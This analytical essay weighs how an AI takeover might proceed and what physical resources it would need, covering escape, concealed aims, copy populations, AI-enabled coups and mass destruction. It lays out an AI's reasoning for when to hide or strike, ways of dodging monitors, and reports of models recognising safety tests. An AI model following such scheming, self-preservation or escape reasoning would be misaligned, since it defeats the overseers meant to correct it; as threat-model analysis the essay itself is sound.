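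In 2025, a group of AI agents organised a storytelling event in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this event, along with the hundreds of people who turned up in Dublin for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. The Dublin crowd is weak evidence that AI can gather people on its own, because humans ran the website that published the AI-written announcement. It shows only that a written announcement can draw a crowd to a parade.

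In February 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. A Wired reporter who offered his services there found few jobs, and most of those were publicity for AI companies. Many people were evidently willing to work for AI agents, but few agents had both money and useful tasks to offer.

People have also campaigned on an AI's behalf without being asked. When OpenAI withdrew the model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a system trying to win supporters could do. The question is fair, but protesting took very little effort, and OpenAI withdrew the model again in February 2026.

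Human employers who stay out of sight provide better evidence of whether people would do risky work for an AI. Christina Chapman kept dozens of laptops in her Arizona home so that North Korean IT workers could pretend to be in the United States. The workers got jobs at more than 300 companies, and Chapman received a prison sentence of eight and a half years. In 2024, Dylan Earl arranged an arson attack on a London warehouse with links to Ukraine after contact with the Russian mercenary group Wagner over the messaging app Telegram, and he received a 17-year sentence. An AI could make the same offers, and some people would accept them.

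### From a few helpers to an army

A plan that depends on secrecy becomes much riskier as more people join it. Suppose each helper has a 1 percent chance per year of talking to the police or getting caught. Ten helpers would have about a 90 percent chance of keeping the secret for a year. A hundred would have about a 37 percent chance, and a thousand would have almost none.

An AI could partly get around this by hiring people who don't know what they are working on. Most work in a modern economy is already done for strangers. A machine shop will cut a thousand metal brackets for a customer it has never met, and nobody there needs to know that the brackets will hold explosives on drones. This works at large scale as long as the orders look lawful and the payments clear, but once the authorities name the customer, suppliers stop delivering and banks freeze the accounts.

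Money alone doesn't buy many soldiers either. If the Binance thieves could spend everything that escaped the freeze, about $3.6 billion, they could pay 100,000 people $36,000 each for a year. That would leave nothing for weapons, food or transport, and the recruits would need a reason to keep fighting when the pay stopped. Armies usually provide that reason through law, loyalty, training and the threat of punishment. Patel's argument about authority is strongest here, and Hackenburg's finding that a chatbot's influence fades within months matters most here too.

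Fukuyama gives a peaceful example of the same difficulty. Poor cities often lack clean water even though everyone knows what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more, unions fear for their members' jobs, the finance minister has other priorities, and armed gangs profit from selling water by the truckload. He concludes that a superintelligent machine could understand all this and still have no way to overcome it. This is too strong, since politicians sometimes get water systems built by bargaining, which counts as a form of intelligence here. But they need something to bargain with, and it usually takes years.

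An AI might not need an army if it had the help of a small group with a biology laboratory, though recruiting such a group is harder than it sounds. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers, trained scientists and a great deal of money, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s failed. A superintelligence would presumably give better instructions, but its assistants would still have to carry them out correctly. Killing people also would not in itself give the AI the means to maintain its electricity supply.

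Automation could remove the need for recruits. Alt and colleagues point out that a coup normally requires thousands of soldiers to go along with it, which is the last check on anyone planning one. In a heavily automated military, only a few people at the top would have to agree, and an AI that controlled the force might not need even them. No country has a military like that yet. Ukraine uses many drones, but it still needs people to build them, carry them to the front, fit the explosives and, in most cases, steer.

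## What different takeover scenarios need in resources

The tank objection is very strong against an AI agent that escapes from a test with a stolen password and an hour's access to someone else's server. It barely applies to an agent that runs a government's drone factories and flies the drones, because that agent already has the weapons and would only have to stop taking orders.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, names three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect how badly a loss of control could go. Criticality is the importance of the systems it deals with, such as power grids or banks. Access is the set of channels through which it can act. Permissions are what it is allowed to do, such as run code or move money. These features are separate from intelligence, so a model that answers questions about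 late parcels is less dangerous than the same model in a cloud company, where it could create new servers.

According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the safety report says that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. They may disagree partly because they imagine different starting points.

### A single system escapes and people notice

Suppose a model copies itself out of a company's data centre, and the company finds out the next day. The model has a server for the moment and whatever passwords it took. It still needs money, more compute, helpers, weapons and electricity that nobody can cut off, and it has to get them while people are looking for it.

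When titotal wrote about the extra queen, he had this case in mind. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He assumes a machine 100 times smarter than a person at everything people do, then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone player has to defeat every nation without dying. He thinks no strategy wins it consistently.

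Hoel's best example is StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time. He expects that great human players with a 30-second head start would consistently beat a superintelligence, because thinking 100 times faster doesn't make the game run any faster. He compares a superintelligence facing humanity to a player who starts with one worker on a map covered with the opponent's bases.

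Hoel reports no such games, and titotal's experience with Stockfish suggests that guesses about how big a handicap has to be can be wrong. But whatever the right number of seconds is, an AI would still have to wait for things to get built. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first designs to large-scale production. An AI could shorten the design work, but it would have to do the rest while the police were pursuing it.

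Each way of getting resources also becomes harder once people know what the AI is doing. If the AI seized territory to get around frozen bank accounts, other countries could blockade that territory. It could hire a charismatic human to win followers on its behalf, but then it would depend on him, and he might decide to keep the power for himself.

Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would lose to a superintelligence. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their comparison with "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". A superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and find strategies nobody had anticipated. But the modern military in this comparison already has its weapons. A modern general sent back to 1825 alone and unarmed would lose to the cavalry, even if he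 knew all about machine guns.

Kraus describes an argument that a superintelligence could quickly develop the technology it needed for a takeover. It would learn all it could from existing data, run advanced simulations, design its technology to work despite any remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could save a great deal of time, but doubts it would make something like microscopic self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

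One of Hoel's readers pointed out that surviving is much easier than conquering. The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers starting in 2008, and security companies were still finding it on hundreds of thousands ten years later, even though it was well known. A large AI model would be harder to hide because it needs powerful chips and far more storage, but a copy might still last for years somewhere.

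Such a copy could meet the safety report's definition of loss of control, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". That isn't yet a takeover, since a program can persist without governing anything, as Conficker did.

An escaped system might also have a sponsor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that people could deliberately release highly agentic AI systems. In April 2023 an anonymous user ran ChaosGPT, an agent built on OpenAI's models, and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons on the Web and posted on Twitter. A much more capable agent with a rich sponsor would start with legal bank accounts, paid-for servers and somebody to sign for deliveries, most of what the agents of 2026 lacked.

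### A system hides its aims until it is strong

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect people to notice in time. In the main story of their book, as Scott Alexander describes it in his review for Astral Codex Ten, an AI called Sable hides its aims from the company that made it. Copies of Sable steal the model's weights, hack cryptocurrency to pay for servers and recruit people who believe Sable is their boyfriend. They also build automated factories and sabotage rival AI companies. Sable then secretly causes a pandemic, and people give it vast amounts of compute to look for cures.

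Sable doesn't kill everyone at that stage, because it needs people to maintain the data centres. It gets rid of them only when it has enough robots, or good enough nanotechnology, to keep the power on. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore build the tank objection into their plot, since their AI is brilliant early on but still spends most of the story collecting hardware.

Would waiting work? Let $p_0$ be an AI's chance of success if it acts now, $p_1$ its chance if it acts in a year, and $h$ the chance that people discover or replace it in the meantime. If it cares only about taking over, it should wait when

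$$(1-h)\,p_1 > p_0$$

Suppose $h$ is 20 percent. If waiting would raise an AI's chance of success from 1 percent to 5 percent, its chance after accounting for $h$ is 4 percent, so it should wait. If waiting would raise its chance from 60 percent to 70 percent, accounting for $h$ leaves only 56 percent, so it should act now.

A weak AI therefore has good reason to keep quiet, as the commenter on titotal's post argued. But the commenter also assumed that it would stay quiet until it was sure of winning, and that would often be a mistake. An AI in danger of discovery should gamble earlier, and sometimes it would lose. (One that would be fairly content to go on working for people might never gamble at all.)

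A patient AI runs a high risk of being replaced. OpenAI, for example, withdrew GPT-4o less than two years after releasing it. The AI would need a successor that shared its aims, or a copy running somewhere its owner didn't know about.

Waiting also helps an AI only if it gains power faster than its rivals, and the need for secrecy limits what it can collect. It can quietly gather passwords, hidden ways back into computers and the trust of the people it works for, but it can't build a tank factory without being noticed. In practice, it would be waiting for people to put physical resources within its reach.

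Kraus suggests making hiding harder by having cheap, fast AI models check other systems' memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. He also suggests that developers treat it as a warning when a model starts reasoning in a language they can't follow, which happens in the Sable story. He objects that Sable's makers do no real safety testing of a machine that can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, and that nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. The criticism is fair, but it became less decisive in June 2026, when OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the test go on.

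Models can already hide things to a limited extent. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of the company's safety tests as tests, and that a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings so that it no longer took the situation for a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models that try to evade oversight in laboratories typically fail in basic ways or get caught. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers can count only the attempts they catch.

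Other AI systems might expose or fight a hidden one. Kraus expects there could be billions of competent agents by the time a superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents could make a deal with each other that left humans out. Amodei worries that the same fault could appear in all of the systems at once, because AI companies use similar training methods and many systems may descend from a few base models.

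The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both Amodei and Yudkowsky, since hundreds of agents joined it within days. But those agents all worked for one company and were trying to pass the same test. Agents with different aims would have to rely on each other's promises, and any of them might do better by informing on the rest. Kraus is probably right that people wouldn't need every system to be loyal, since one well-placed informer could be enough.

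### A large population of roughly human-level AIs

Karnofsky's 2022 essay on Cold Takes does without a genius. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes $10^{30}$ calculations, and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ calculations a second. The computers that trained it could then supply

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

of running time, or 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves.

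Karnofsky was imagining a system built around 2036, with a much larger training run than any whose size outsiders have estimated. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ calculations. If each copy needed as much computation as Karnofsky assumed, that would be enough to run only about 160,000 copies for a year.

However, today's models seem to need less computing power than he assumed. A model that uses 100 billion of its parameters for each word or part of a word needs about $2 \times 10^{11}$ calculations to produce one. At ten a second, it would need a fiftieth of his figure, and the compute used to train Grok 4 could run about 8 million copies for a year. The real number of copies would be lower, because chips work less efficiently when producing text than when training.

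Amodei also thinks the hardware that trains a powerful model could run millions of copies of it by about 2027, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Five million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 250 million people, which is close to the population in Karnofsky's scenario, but about nine years earlier. The copies would still have to wait for deliveries, and Amodei allows for such delays.

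The number of copies matters only if they are as capable as Karnofsky assumed. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents still reliably failed at longer tasks and couldn't operate alone for as long as a loss of control would require. In May METR found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Running a secret organisation for years would require much more than that, but the safety report's judgement is already somewhat out of date.

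There is now also evidence about whether copies would cooperate. In 2022 Karnofsky suggested in a footnote that AIs might open email accounts and write to each other. OpenAI's agents have since found their own way to exchange messages and divide up work.

An Nvidia H100 chip does at most about $10^{15}$ calculations a second, enough to run ten of Karnofsky's copies. Running 300 million copies would take 30 million chips and roughly 40 gigawatts of electricity, more than Britain uses on average. Newer chips use less power for the same work, but the copies would still need very large data centers in known locations.

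People would pay for all this because the copies did useful work. So a large AI population would start with resources but lack secure control of them. Karnofsky says it would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where people couldn't shut it down. Human allies might rent the property in their own names, so that it looked like any other business. Or the copies might stay in a company's data centre and produce false records, while the owners believed the copies were earning profits.

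He compares the danger to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid attacking the government until they see a chance to win together. But revolutionaries can grow food and hide with relatives, while the copies would constantly depend on electricity from the people they were planning to overthrow, so a single mistake about when to act could end the whole population of copies.

Keeping the number of AIs small wouldn't necessarily be safe either. Karnofsky quotes Carl Shulman, who describes a world with plenty of computers and few AIs as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped system could earn money, rent idle machines and run copies of itself on them. This would work only if the system could get past the customer checks that gave models trouble in AISI's tests, and if owners left valuable chips idle.

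Amodei thinks "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He calls the AIs' lack of bodies the best counterargument, but answers that they could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars, design better robots, or pay and manipulate people.

For the next few years, AIs attempting a takeover would need people for most physical work, because there are so few capable robots. People work for strangers, but they expect wages every month and know they can go to court if the wages stop. A population of AIs could pay wages if it kept its bank accounts, but it would find it harder to provide a court where workers could claim unpaid wages.

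### People hand over the resources

Businesses, governments and armies may give AI systems control of physical resources because the systems do the work well. The tank objection then has very little force, since the AI doesn't have to earn, steal or build a tank if somebody has already put it in charge of one.

Alexander thinks this is the most likely course. In the 2000s, people told Yudkowsky that nobody would be stupid enough to connect a dangerous AI to the Internet or a factory, and he answered with ingenious ways it might escape. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that the only reasonable answer today is "lol", because investors will compete to build the AI its factories. He thinks Sable's thefts and plagues are unnecessary for the same reason. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective similarly replied to Hoel that humanity could simply hand over control.

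*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose control of their future without any hostile AI or sudden leap in capability. Governments and companies pay attention to people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do the work and fight the wars, that reason weakens. People may then find it harder to reverse the change through votes or strikes.

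A takeover could happen without any single step that looks like a defeat. Suppose Patel's automated firms produce 1 percent of a country's output and grow by 50 percent a year, while their competitors grow by 2 percent. After about 12 years, the automated firms would produce more than half of the output, without stealing anything and by selling customers what they wanted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path that ends with people losing their jobs to AI and no longer being able to afford what they need to survive.

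The automated firms would still have human shareholders, though, who could replace the AI managers or vote themselves large dividends. Oil is a rough comparison, because it also gives a government income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work. Many oil states are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that people could keep control of an economy that hardly needs their labour if they have strong institutions before the change. However, Norway's government still needs Norwegians as officials, soldiers and police.

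*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people steadily lose power. Mass unemployment could instead lead to strikes, new laws or a government that bans the machines. These responses would be most effective early, while companies and armies still needed people.

Taking resources back from AI systems gets harder as an economy comes to depend on them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Engineers knew how to fix that one program, and nobody was trying to remove it. A country that switched off the AI systems running its hospitals, ports and power stations might face similar disruption for months, and would need people who remembered how to do the work without them.

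Human leaders might also use AI to seize power. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to save the old regime. Members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, some tank crews changed sides, and the coup collapsed within three days. The plotters had far more physical resources than their opponents, but they needed people to use those resources.

AI could remove that weakness. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government then buys. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to AI systems that are much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and designing weapons.

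Amodei has much the same fear. He is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, but he also names democratic governments and AI companies like his own. A head of state already has an army, a treasury and legal authority. The AI needs to be intelligent enough to replace the people who might refuse orders, and many jobs in a security force require far less than genius.

A coup of this kind puts a person in charge, so it isn't in itself an AI takeover. But the new ruler would depend entirely on AI systems. Roman emperors similarly depended on the Praetorian Guard, and in AD 193 the guards murdered one emperor and auctioned the throne. If the AI systems had aims of their own, they would have to remove only the ruler to take power, rather than defeat humanity.

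The remedy is to keep enough people in positions where they can refuse an order, and to limit what any one system may do, but competition discourages both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies may face pressure to reduce safeguards such as limited permissions when these take time or cost money. A general could face the same pressure if his drones must wait for human approval and his enemy's don't.

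### Destruction without conquest

An AI might do terrible harm with far fewer resources than it would need to seize power. Amodei explains in a footnote that seizing power requires becoming stronger than everyone else, whereas a weak attacker can cause great destruction if the harm is much easier to cause than to prevent.

He thinks biology is the worst case, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccination and treatment require many people to organise quickly. He expects computer attacks to be easier to defend against and much less likely to kill. He mainly fears people using an AI as an adviser, but a hostile AI with human helpers would have the same advantage.

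People could also lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption could cause this. If attacks stopped a country's payments, telephones and power stations for a year, its government might no longer govern, and the AI responsible might also have stopped running.

Killing everyone would be far harder than causing a catastrophe. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that it would be extremely difficult, but they couldn't rule it out. People are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. An AI would need to have the goal of causing extinction, gain control of important physical systems,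 get help from people who didn't understand the purpose, and keep running after its human maintainers were gone.

An AI that didn't care about its own survival could do without the last of these. An AI with goals beyond the attack would have to build its robots and power supply first, as Sable does. The tank objection is therefore weak against the claim that AI could kill very large numbers of people, but much stronger against the claim that it could kill everyone and keep operating.

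Yudkowsky and Soares say in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on their book's website, that the most likely outcome is instead that an AI uses up the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process. In the Sable story, one way humanity might die is that waste heat from Sable's factories boils the oceans. This kind of destruction would take more resources than ruling the world, so it could happen only after the AI had won.

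An AI might also threaten harm instead of causing it. Karnofsky suggests in Cold Takes that an AI headquarters could become capable of enough destruction that people would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. A credible threat could protect a few servers for a long time, but it wouldn't make other people do much of what the AI wanted, judging by North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and still can't get its neighbours to lift sanctions.

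Defences against destruction have to be in place before an attack. AI companies can block dangerous requests, and Amodei says Anthropic's filters for biological weapons add close to 5 percent to the cost of running some of its models. Laboratories can control who uses their equipment, and governments can watch for new diseases and prepare vaccines. These measures also work against human attackers.

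| Scenario | What the AI starts with | What it must still obtain | What intelligence does | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It escapes early and people notice | A copy of itself and some stolen access | Nearly everything | Helps it hide and find a sponsor | Shutdown, frozen accounts and slow construction |
| It hides its aims | The compute and access its job provides | Independence from its owner | Deceives monitors and chooses when to act | Discovery, replacement or rival AIs |
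| A large population of AIs | Data centres that people pay for | A secure base and physical labour | Does the work of millions and coordinates it | Cutting the power, or informers among the AIs |
| People hand over resources | Firms, public services or weapons | Freedom from being overruled | Makes the AI worth employing | People who can still refuse orders and do the work |
| Destruction without conquest | Access to dangerous systems or to human helpers | Much less than ruling requires, unless it means to outlive humanity | Finds what is hard to defend | Controls on access, and defences prepared in advance |
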